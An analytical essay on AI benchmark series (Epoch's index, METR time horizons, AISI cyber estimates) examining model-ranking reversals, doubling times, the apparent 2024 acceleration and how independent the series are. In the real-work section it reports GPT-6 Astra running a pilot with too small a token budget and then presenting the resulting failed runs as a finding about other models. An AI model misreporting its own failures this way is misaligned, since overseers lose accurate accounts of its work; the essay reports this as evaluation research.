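Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in December as the time open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. The Chinese models look about three months behind on Raschka's measure and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Some of the difference may be due to the subject, but the two figures are also based on different models, dates and scores.

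CAISI's September 2025 comparison of DeepSeek and American models is too old to settle whether the gaps the American government measures match Epoch's. It also reports gaps as differences in scores, whereas Barry and Raschka report them as time. A proper check would require both organizations to score the same models within a few months of each other, and CAISI's scores to be converted into months of progress. Agreement on the order alone would be weak evidence, since most tests put the best American models ahead of the best Chinese ones.

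GLM-5.3 beats some American models on particular tests. On AutomationBench-AA, it scored 62%, two points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. But open-weight models struggled in Epoch's trial of real work, even on well-defined tasks. Both results may be right, since business workflows and research assignments require different things. Nobody has yet shown, though, that GLM-5.3's two-point lead would appear again in a second run.

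### Real work

In its trial, Epoch tests models on work that its own staff do. For the October version, researchers chose 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Six models received about the same background as a new employee and had one unassisted attempt at each task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored the results against the standard for employees, where 100% means that Epoch could hand over the task.

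Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the two models that change places between software and the general index, both scored 65% on this test. However, with only 11 tasks and one attempt at each, the trial could easily miss a real difference between them. If a model's scores typically vary by 25 points from task to task, the standard error of its average is about 7.5 points.

All the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work that needs judgement. The two leaders failed in different ways. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models under test. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. Before final scoring, the researchers removed one basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1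 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

These examples suggest that the models have different weaknesses, but one failure per model is only anecdotal evidence. A trial that repeated each task several times and reported scores for each area would show whether Fable 5.1 is better at charts and worse at design than its rival.

By November, the newer versions of both models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index, but they fell short of the standard for employees in Hong's later trial.

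Models also change places within a single work test. On AA-Briefcase, which measures long assignments in knowledge work, Artificial Analysis put GPT-6 Astra about 90 Elo points above GPT-5.6 Sol, which corresponds to winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. But GPT-5.6 Sol led all models on the quality of presentation, and Astra did worse on it than its predecessor. The overall order therefore depends on how the test weights presentation against analysis.

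### Which reversals exceed the error margins

The table compares six pairs of models. A dash means the evidence above includes no comparison. Points refer to Epoch's indices unless the cell names another test. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the software column uses METR's 50% time horizon on suite 1.1.

| Models | General index | Mathematics | Software | Biology | Cybersecurity | Real work | Does a reversal exceed the margins? |
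|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | Astra by 2 to 3 points | Astra, with a record score | Fable 5.1 by 3 points | – | – | Level at 65% in Epoch's trial | No, but Astra's software weakness recurs in GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro by 1 point | – | Opus 4.5 by 35% | – | – | – | No |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5.5 by about 18 points | – | – | GPT-5.5 on the VCT, Opus 4 on two other tests | – | – | Unclear, because Opus 4 refused over half of both tests |
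| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 by about 4 points | – | – | GPT-5.2 by 3 percentage points on World Class Bio | – | – | Only the margin for repeated runs, not the margin for the choice of questions |
| Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | – | – | – | – | Mythos Preview by 3 points, and level or ahead in AISI's tests | – | No reversal |
| GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3 | – | – | – | – | Astra by 11 points | Astra by 7 percentage points on AutomationBench-AA | No reversal, and the cybersecurity gap exceeds the margins |

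## Agreement on how fast AI is improving

Epoch's index and METR's time horizons rank Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in opposite orders, but both show the best models improving faster since 2024 than before. The rate of progress is measured across models released years apart, so errors that reverse the order of two rivals, often released only weeks apart, may barely change it.

### Why a trend can survive errors in the scores

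Evaluators usually give the rate as a *doubling time*, the time in which the best models' time horizon doubles. To estimate it, they plot the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fit a straight line:

log₂ h = a + t/D

Here *h* is the horizon, *t* the release date, *D* the doubling time and *a* the height of the line. Suppose that METR had timed slower workers, which made every horizon *k* times too long. The line becomes

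log₂(k·h) = (a + log₂ k) + t/D

If a measurement overstates every time horizon by the same factor *k*, the doubling time *D* stays the same, but models appear to reach a given horizon earlier by *D* × log₂ *k*. With a doubling time of four months, horizons that are ten times too long bring that date forward by about 13 months.

Model-specific errors don't cancel like this, but they partly average out. If they are independent, the standard error of the slope, in doublings per year, is

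σ / (s_t × √n)

where σ is the typical error in one model's horizon, measured in doublings, s_t the standard deviation of the release dates in years, and *n* the number of models.

As of January 2026, METR's suite 1.1 had 11 record-setting models, all released since 2023. If each time horizon is off by a factor of 1.5, or 0.58 doublings, and the release dates have a standard deviation of 0.85 years, the standard error of the growth rate is 0.21 doublings a year. METR estimates 2.8 doublings a year, a doubling time of 131 days, so the 95% interval would run from about 114 to 153 days. METR's published interval, 107 to 161 days, is only a little wider.

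If two of those models were released three months apart, the newer one's true horizon should be about 1.6 times as long. With errors of the same size, its measured horizon would still be shorter about one time in five. If the two models were released in the same week, the errors alone could determine their measured order. A series can therefore estimate the rate of improvement to within 20% and still rank many neighbouring models in the wrong order.

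### The published rates

In March 2025, METR first estimated a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025. By January 2026, with models from late 2025 added, the estimate from the old suite was 196 days, or about six and a half months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

In cybersecurity, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months. Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder. A software engineer working alone applied METR's method to five cybersecurity benchmarks in 2025 and got about five months. Epoch AI instead measures progress on its index in points per year.

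| Series | Period | Rate | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, old suite | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days |
| METR, old suite | Since 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 days |
| METR, suite 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days |
| METR, old suite | Since 2024 | 109 days | – |
| METR, suite 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | – |
| METR, with longer tasks | Reported November 2026 | 3.6 months | – |
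| METR, 80% horizon, as AISI calculated it | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 4.0 months with Claude Mythos Preview |
| METR, nine benchmarks | Reported 2025 | About 4 months (median) | 2.5 to 17 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | Reported November 2025 | 8 months | – |
| AISI, cybersecurity, 80% horizon | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 4.1 to 5.0 months when any one model is left out |
| Lyptus, cybersecurity | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | – |
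| Lyptus, cybersecurity | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | – |
| Solo study, cybersecurity | Reported 2025 | About 5 months | – |
| Epoch's index | December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 points |
| Epoch's index | April 2024 to December 2025 | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 points |

The estimated rate of improvement depends more on the period measured than on the evaluator. METR and Lyptus both get a much shorter doubling time from models released since 2024 than from models released since 2019. News reports often omit the period. Newsroom America, for example, attributes a doubling time of four months to METR's original chart, but METR gave seven months for that chart.

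AISI made the closest like-for-like comparison. It calculated METR's doubling time at 80% reliability from OpenAI's o1-preview onward, which roughly matches the reliability level and starting date of AISI's own cybersecurity estimate. The result was 4.2 months, within AISI's range of 4.1 to 5.0 months. Each organization wrote its own tasks and used its own scaffolds, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two versions of one suite would be.

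AISI's range, however, shows only how far the estimate moves when AISI leaves out any one model. It is not a confidence interval and does not account for the choice of tasks. If the six longest tasks happen to be easy for AI, the estimated recent horizons are too long and the estimated doubling time is too short. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were also well above the 4.7-month trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

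METR notes in its list of limitations that time horizons differ by orders of magnitude between domains, even though horizons on the median benchmark in its 2025 check doubled about as fast as on its own software tasks. Doubling times in that check also varied widely, from 2.5 to 17 months. In some domains the method hardly works. Nguyen and Fithian point out that in METR's test on video understanding, the time a task takes people poorly predicted whether an AI would succeed. A critic in Transformer, an AI publication, also objects that these benchmarks share many of the flaws of METR's, so those flaws could explain why the results agree.

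Small differences in doubling time also compound quickly. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year and about 100-fold in two, while one that doubles every 5.7 months grows 4.3-fold in a year and about 18-fold in two. Rounded to whole months, both fit the description "every four to six months", but the resulting forecasts differ more than fivefold after two years.

Epoch's rule of thumb is that five points on its index match one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, the index implies a doubling time of about 7.2 months before April 2024 and 3.9 months afterwards, close to METR's figures. This match is partly circular, because Epoch worked out the rule by comparing its index with METR's horizons, so it is more informative that both series speed up.

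### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch looked for a change of pace in the scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 had set a record. It fitted a line with one bend, tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and chose the date that gave the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The slope after that date is 1.85 times the slope before it, which Epoch describes as a 90% acceleration. Epoch also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, in October 2024.

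A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch compared the two using two standard scores that penalize extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line did better on one score in 90% of the samples and on the other in about 80%.

The two accelerations are compatible in size, since Epoch's 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier pace includes the other estimate. Their dates agree less well, because Epoch's interval for the start of its acceleration runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the other acceleration is dated slightly later, to October 2024.

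OpenAI's o1 may explain much of the difference. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and the full o1 in December. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. On Epoch's index, o1 scored seven points above o1-preview, the equivalent of about 1.4 doublings. METR's horizon rose only 0.8 doublings between the two models, from 22 minutes to 39, perhaps partly because METR ran o1 at medium effort and Epoch used high. Epoch's line is continuous, so it can't jump at a single model. To get near the high scores from December 2024 onward, it has to steepen earlier, which would put the bend before the models that caused it.

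A later analysis allowed for such a jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress: the general index, METR's horizons on suite 1.1, and indexes built from mathematics tests and from WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted each curve to the results of earlier models and scored how well it predicted the results of models released in the next six months.

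For the first three measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores rose two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did show acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The agreement may therefore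 hold only for work of this kind.

Epoch also checked whether the acceleration came from companies releasing models more often, because more frequent records can look like faster progress. It prepared the data in four ways, including one that spread each gain evenly over the days between records, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

The size of any speed-up depends on the starting date. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts METR's doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. The 2024 figure can be reproduced by measuring from the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which has a horizon of 8.6 minutes, to o1. METR's own fit since 2024, which excludes that GPT-4 and includes the strong models of late 2025, gives 109 days on the same suite.

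AI progress at Anthropic may have accelerated a second time. METR had access to the company's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

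Public scores on Epoch's index give a rough check. Anthropic's best score rose about 12.5 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.6) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 (146.4). It then rose about 24 points a year, nearly twice as fast, to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

The rate of improvement in the best score from any company rose less, from about 15 points a year to about 21. Part of the doubling in Anthropic's rate therefore comes from overtaking OpenAI, which led in October 2025. Epoch has since revised some of the older scores by two or three points, so these rates are approximate.

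### Errors that tilt the line

The argument that errors cancel fails when they grow or shrink with release date. If a method overstates newer models' horizons more than older ones', the line tilts:

measured slope = true slope + e

where *e* is the number of doublings by which the error grows each year. An error like this can leave every model in its place and still change the rate.

METR's move to suite 1.1 hardly changed the order of the models, but it lowered the horizons of the old GPT-4 models and raised those of recent ones. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress. The doubling time did shorten by about 20%, but the growth rate rose by 26%, from 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8. Horizons multiply by 4.6 a year at the old rate and by about seven at the new one.

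Part of the change in doubling time comes from the choice of models, because METR rescored fewer than half of them on the new suite. Comparing the same two models on both suites avoids this problem. Between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time is 172 days on the old suite and 151 on the new one, a drop of 12%, compared with 21% in METR's full fits.

METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, from 195.8 to 196.5 days, but METR reused the old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning the models.

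METR's correction in March also lowered the measured rate of improvement, because it shortened recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and older ones by less. If the correction had grown steadily from zero to 20% over two years, it would have lengthened a doubling time of 131 days to about 139, a small change compared with the effect of moving to the new suite.

Combining figures from different suites can produce a much larger error. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours on suite 1.1 in early 2026, and public models reached 27 hours on the new tasks in November. Calculating a doubling time from those two figures gives nearly eight months, more than twice the 3.6 months that METR reported. This is probably because the new tasks are harder for their length, in which case Opus 4.6 would have scored lower on them.

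In a reanalysis published in November 2026, ErnestScribbler tested how much errors in the human task times affect the rate of improvement. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, the systematic timing error that changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months.

METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, a bias that could still change the rate and that ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test. The listed times for those tasks would then be too short, which would understate the horizons of the newest models most. If the people who did the eight-hour tasks were 1.5 times as fast as those who did the one-minute tasks, and the difference grew steadily with task length, the true doubling time would be about 6% shorter than the published one. For it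 to be 20% shorter, the people who did the eight-hour tasks would have to be nearly five times as fast.

From GPT-4 in March 2023 until Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached about 30 minutes in October 2024, the best models' horizons were in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes. A small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot in that range, so models with steadily rising ability would show fast growth followed by a slowdown. METR's straight-line method largely hides this effect, and its chart follows ability closely. The 2024 acceleration on METR's chart is therefore better evidence of faster gains in ability than of faster growth in the length of tasks that models can do.

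### Which growth curve fits

A single doubling time makes sense only if growth is exponential, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's logistic curve produces the straight line almost automatically, since a model that solves one more task will tend to land on the line. A commenter on the essay pointed out that many other curves give the same exponential trend.

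The average scores that Epoch lists next to METR's horizons provide a check that doesn't require fitting a curve. On METR's old tasks, GPT-4 averaged 36% in March 2023, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48% in June 2024 and Opus 4.5 75% in November 2025. Scores therefore rose about nine percentage points a year between the first two models and 19 between the last two.

Over the whole stretch, each doubling of the horizon corresponded to a gain of about seven points. The essay is right that the horizon is close to a relabelled average score. But the pace at which models gain those points doubled, and METR's curve can't determine that pace because it does not use release dates.

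Several growth curves describe the results so far about equally well. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four to the suite 1.1 data: a straight line, a quadratic that speeds up steadily, a power law that can speed up or slow down, and an S-curve that levels off. Their predictive scores were too close to pick a winner. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1, but the forecasts soon separate:

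| Curve | Models reach a one-month horizon | Models reach a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The S-curve almost never reaches even a one-month horizon. These intervals show the uncertainty within each curve, and Moss warns that they are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact. The choice of curve adds more uncertainty. For the 125-year horizon, the best estimates from the straight line and the quadratic are two and a half years apart.

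In the discussion, a METR researcher replied that data going back to GPT-2 in 2019 should favour the straight line or a slightly faster power law. Moss then refitted the curves to all of METR's models. Their scores were still too close to tell the curves apart, and the results showed a kink that a single smooth curve fits poorly. This is consistent with Epoch's finding that two separate lines predict best.

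Moss's preferred way of calculating 80% horizons makes them about ten times shorter, which delays the forecast date of a one-month horizon by about 20 months on the straight line and 11 on the quadratic. METR's researchers dispute the tenfold figure, but even if it is right, it would lower the horizons without changing how fast they grow.

Results from 2026 don't settle which curve is right. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after suite 1.1 came out, put growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November, so the slowdown had not yet appeared. This doubling time is shorter than Moss's 4.3 months, as expected if growth is accelerating, but METR changed its tasks between the two estimates.

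### Rates for work that is hard to check

All the doubling times above come from tasks that a program can mark or that have fixed answers. Nobody has published a comparable rate for work that needs judgement. METR's staff graded models' designs for new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that the best models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". This shows progress, but two grades on a verbal scale don't give a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

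Naam argues that progress on real work is much slower than on benchmarks. OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew far less between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

Four months is a short period for measuring a trend. At METR's pace, the horizon should grow by 1.1 doublings in that time. If each end of the comparison is off by a factor of 1.3, the typical error is about half a doubling, or nearly half the expected gain. Employees may also give better models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. A gap that kept widening for another year would be much stronger evidence that AI is progressing at different speeds on benchmarks and inside companies.

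## How independent the series are

METR, AISI and Epoch AI all found that the best models have improved faster since 2024. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had measured progress separately, because Epoch's index now includes METR's results and AISI calculates its time horizons with METR's method.

Two series are independent if knowing the error in one series' score for a model doesn't help you predict the error in the other's. Their errors may be related because the organizations that produce them use the same tasks, or judge how hard the tasks are from the same people's completion times. One organization may copy the other's scores into its own series. Both may fit the same kind of curve, run their tests on the same software, or depend on the same developers for access to the models. Even without these links, both may test skills that developers are currently training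 for, and will then overstate how good the models are at other work.

Let r be the correlation between two series' errors for the same model. (In the earlier comparisons of two models, r was the correlation between the models' errors within one series.) If n series have errors of the same variance s² and every pair correlates at r, the variance of their average is s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m fully independent series would have a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of independent series:

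m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Four series whose errors correlate at r = 0.6 are equivalent to 4/2.8, or about 1.4, independent series. Adding more series of the same kind helps little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, about 1.7 here. At r = 0.2, four series are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones.

Suppose four series each put model A ahead of model B by one standard error of the gap. One series alone gives an 84% probability that A is better. All four together give 98% if their errors are independent, but only 88% if their errors correlate at 0.6. Correlated errors also make unanimous agreement weaker evidence. If A and B were equally good, four independent series would all rank the same model first one time in eight, but four series whose errors correlate at 0.6 would do so nearly half the time.

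The 0.6 is only an illustration. The real correlation depends on how the organizations are connected, and some connections matter much more than others.

### METR's results inside Epoch's index

When Epoch launched its index, its staff wrote in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that they might add METR's results later. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists METR Time Horizons among the 59 benchmarks that the index combines to score 264 models. Epoch probably added it within months of the launch, because the newest METR result in Epoch AI's study of how benchmarks correlate is for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, and Epoch already describes all the benchmarks in that study as inputs to the index.

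Epoch's index now includes METR's results, so regressing METR's time horizons on it would be partly circular, which the regression at launch was not. According to its benchmark page *METR Time Horizons*, Epoch takes the horizons directly from METR's analysis, so any error in METR's measurements passes into the index. The index probably uses METR's average success rates instead of the horizons in hours, because it accepts only scores between 0 and 1.

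The index's overlap with METR matters less for models with more benchmark results. If the index were a simple average of k results, including METR's, with independent errors of equal size, its error would have a correlation of 1/√k with METR's. That is 0.5 for a model with four results, the minimum for inclusion, and 0.2 for a model with 25.

The scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro indicate the likely size of the effect. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by two points on Epoch's index. GPT-5.2 now leads by two points, and it also ranks higher in METR's results. Converted to index points using the regression, METR's result for GPT-5.2 was about four points better than the index had predicted, and its result for Gemini 3 Pro was about 1.4 points worse. If each model had 15 benchmark results of equal weight, adding METR's would have moved the gap by about 0.4 points, a tenth of the four-point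 change. Other benchmarks must therefore explain most of the change, unless METR's results have far more weight than the rest.

### Scores that the developers supply

Of the index's 59 benchmarks, Epoch runs 13 itself and takes 32 from outside leaderboards. For the other 14, it relies on scores reported by developers. Most of those 14 are older tests, such as MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K, which the best models saturated long ago. These older tests help set the lower end of the scale but can hardly affect the order of the current top models.

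Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the research behind it, and members of its AGI Safety & Alignment team worked on the paper. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product over which Epoch has full rights. The formula doesn't take into account which company made a model, so a sponsor could influence the ranking only through the choice of benchmarks. Epoch publishes the list of benchmarks and the code.

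In biology, developers run the same test as the outside evaluator, SecureBio. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined eight companies' safety documents and found that SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test was one of the three most common public tests in them. A developer's score on that test and SecureBio's own score for the same model come from the same 322 questions. A match would show that the scoring is repeatable, but not that a different set of virology questions would rank the models the same way, because both scores share any error from the choice of questions.

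Developers may also have reasons to inflate some scores and understate others. A high score on a general benchmark is good advertising, so Epoch worries about cherry-picking. A high score on a test of dangerous biology can oblige a company to add costly safeguards, so Ho and Berg suggest that companies have an incentive to understate it or test too little. They would trust outside evaluators more, but at the time of writing those evaluators tested less often and sometimes didn't name the models.

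Anthropic's internal version of the index uses Epoch's method and much of its data. Anthropic revised the naming in its Mythos Preview system card because the internal version was easy to confuse with the public leaderboard.

METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had accelerated 1.9-fold also comes from this internal index, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR did the analysis, but the method came from Epoch and many of the scores came from Anthropic. Epoch's public scores also show Anthropic improving nearly twice as fast since autumn 2025, but this is weak corroboration because the two indexes share a method and much of their data.

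The same question arises when a developer cites an outside evaluator. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 presents METR's testing of Mythos 5.1 as consistent with Anthropic's own view of the model. METR's opinion is separate from Anthropic's, but its evidence is independent only where METR ran the tests. If Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for the assessment, any errors in them would affect both conclusions.

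### Software, methods and access

METR, AISI and Epoch AI all use AISI's testing software, Inspect. Epoch runs its own evaluations on it and built two of them, GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, from a public collection of ready-made Inspect tests. A fault in Inspect could therefore affect all three organizations' results. But METR's horizons on its enlarged suite hardly changed when it switched to Inspect, so the shared software is probably one of the weaker sources of dependence between the series.

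The shared method matters more. Like METR, AISI compares models' success rates with the time tasks take people, and it calculates its intervals with the same kind of bootstrap. Both therefore assume that human time is a good measure of difficulty for an AI, and both have few long tasks. AISI did collect its own human timings, though, by timing experts on just over a third of its tasks and using experts' estimates for the rest. Only a few of its six longest tasks have a measured time.

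All the evaluators depend on developers for access to models. METR has received model access and free tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators without special access couldn't test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic didn't release it to the public. METR also works in partnership with AISI.

The public version, Claude Fable 5, has safeguards that can redirect a request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, mostly science questions, and Artificial Analysis kept Opus 4.8's results in Fable 5's score. If Opus 4.8 solves 40% of those tasks and Fable 5 would have solved 60%, the safeguards lower the overall score by 1.6 percentage points. Other evaluators who test the public model the same way will make a similar error. The error affects Fable 5 but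 not its rivals, so several series could give Fable 5 the same rank even though that rank is too low.

Training choices can also distort several series in the same direction. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, every series that uses public tests will make those models look closer to the best closed ones than they are. Private tests reduce the problem, and about 85% of METR's 1.1 suite is private, but a company can still train on the same kind of work that a private test covers.

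Evaluators also look at each other's results. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR noted that the horizon it had measured was consistent with the model's improvements on other benchmarks. This check is sensible, but an evaluator who investigates surprising results more closely than expected ones will find more of the errors that cause disagreement than of those that cause agreement. Published series will then agree more often than the raw measurements did.

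### One doubling time in several reports

The claim that AI's time horizon doubles every seven months comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Kwa, West and colleagues calculated the rate from 170 tasks, including the very short ones they wrote to measure models from before 2023.

METR's chart then spread widely. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research for governments. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. Transformer also notes that publications covering AI, including itself, regularly cite the chart.

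A reader could find METR's trend in an international report, a forecast, a news story and a post by a government institute, but all four take it from the same tasks, run by the same organization. Their errors correlate perfectly (r = 1), so the effective number of sources is 4/4 = 1.

AISI's post on cybersecurity gives two doubling times based on different data. The 4.7-month figure comes from AISI's own tasks, while the 4.2-month figure, which AISI cites in support, is AISI's calculation from METR's data. A later report that quoted both would have two measurements, and adding METR's own page would not give it a third. METR also could not count the 4.2-month figure as outside support, because it is based on METR's own data.

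A claim can also change when it is repeated. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported METR as finding that AI gets twice as good about every seven months. METR had measured the length of tasks that models can complete, which is different from how good the models are. In January 2026, METR had also published a much shorter doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023.

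### One acceleration or one artefact

Gregory Lewis has a more fundamental objection to counting METR and Epoch as separate pieces of evidence. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (August 2026), he argues that the 2024 acceleration in both series may come from the same measurement flaw.

The flaw concerns how sharply tests separate models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML and the visual-puzzle test ARC-AGI, which have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Lewis calculated that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. The ratio was about two without the penalty that Epoch's fit placed on steep slopes.

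Many of the new benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they appeared at about the same time as models trained to reason. Lewis argues that adding these tests to the index shifted what it measures towards what the new models do well. The models' scores would then rise faster than on a fixed mix of tests, even if general ability was improving at a constant rate.

Lewis sees a similar shift in METR's suite, which joins the very short tasks to the longer HCAST tasks. A long task is roughly a chain of short steps. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 95% raises its success rate on a ten-step task from about 35% to about 60%. Steady improvement would therefore look faster once models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. He finds the bend in METR's scores at an average of about 25%, close to where models make that move.

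He thinks the two series may simply share a distortion that arose when evaluators started to "give reasoning tests to the reasoning models". WeirdML also fits this explanation, because it is a single test with a shallow slope and shows no acceleration.

Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may separate models more sharply, in which case Epoch's formula adjusts for the slope and estimates capability correctly. Older benchmarks may also have shallow slopes only because most models in the data score near the floor or ceiling of those benchmarks. He didn't refit the index on earlier or later benchmarks alone because he thought a real change of pace would probably not show up in the smaller dataset.

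Epoch's formula can adjust for differences in slope between benchmarks, but not for differences in the shape of their curves or for changes in the skills they test. The data provide little evidence about the shapes. Ho and colleagues fitted both a logistic curve and a straight line cut off at 0 and 1, which explained about 86% and 87% of the variation, respectively. Lewis expects the acceleration to remain if Epoch used a different curve, and to weaken only mildly if Epoch scored each model solely on benchmarks older than the model.

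AISI's results provide the best reply to Lewis. Its cybersecurity suite has neither Epoch's changing mix of benchmarks nor METR's join between two collections, yet AISI's estimated doubling time also fell, from eight months to 4.7. A change in how companies train models would explain the faster pace in all three series. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes it to one such change, the growing share of computing power that companies use for reinforcement learning.

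The timing of METR's acceleration also counts against Lewis, though less clearly. He places the bend at 25%, and GPT-4 had already averaged 36% on METR's old tasks in March 2023, but the pace of improvement doubled only after mid-2024. However, 66 of the 170 old tasks were very short, so GPT-4 may still have been near the bend.

The reply doesn't rebut Lewis's argument about chains of steps, which applies to any suite whose tasks get longer, including AISI's. The effect Lewis describes could make a real acceleration look larger than it is, but I think it is unlikely to have produced the whole acceleration.

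Lewis's objection matters more for the rate of progress than for the order of the models, and he accepts that benchmarks can usually show which model is better. But changing what the index measures could reorder models with similar scores, since adding difficult coding tests moves up the models that are best at coding.

### The pairs that share least

| Pair of series | What they share | What is separate | What agreement between them can test |
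|---|---|---|---|
| METR and AISI's cyber horizons | Method, Inspect, access from developers | Tasks and human timings | The rate of progress |
| AISI's cyber tests and Epoch's cyber index | Possibly some results | Method, most tasks | The order of models in cybersecurity |
| METR and SecureBio's virology test | Access, effects of safeguards | Tasks, human baselines, scoring | Whether a general ability lies behind both |
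| METR and Epoch's general index | METR's own results, Inspect | The other 58 benchmarks | The order of models, once METR's results are removed |
| Epoch's index and Anthropic's version | Method, data on most models | Anthropic's internal benchmarks | Little |
| SecureBio's and developers' virology scores | All 322 questions | Runs, prompts, treatment of refusals | Whether the scoring is repeatable |

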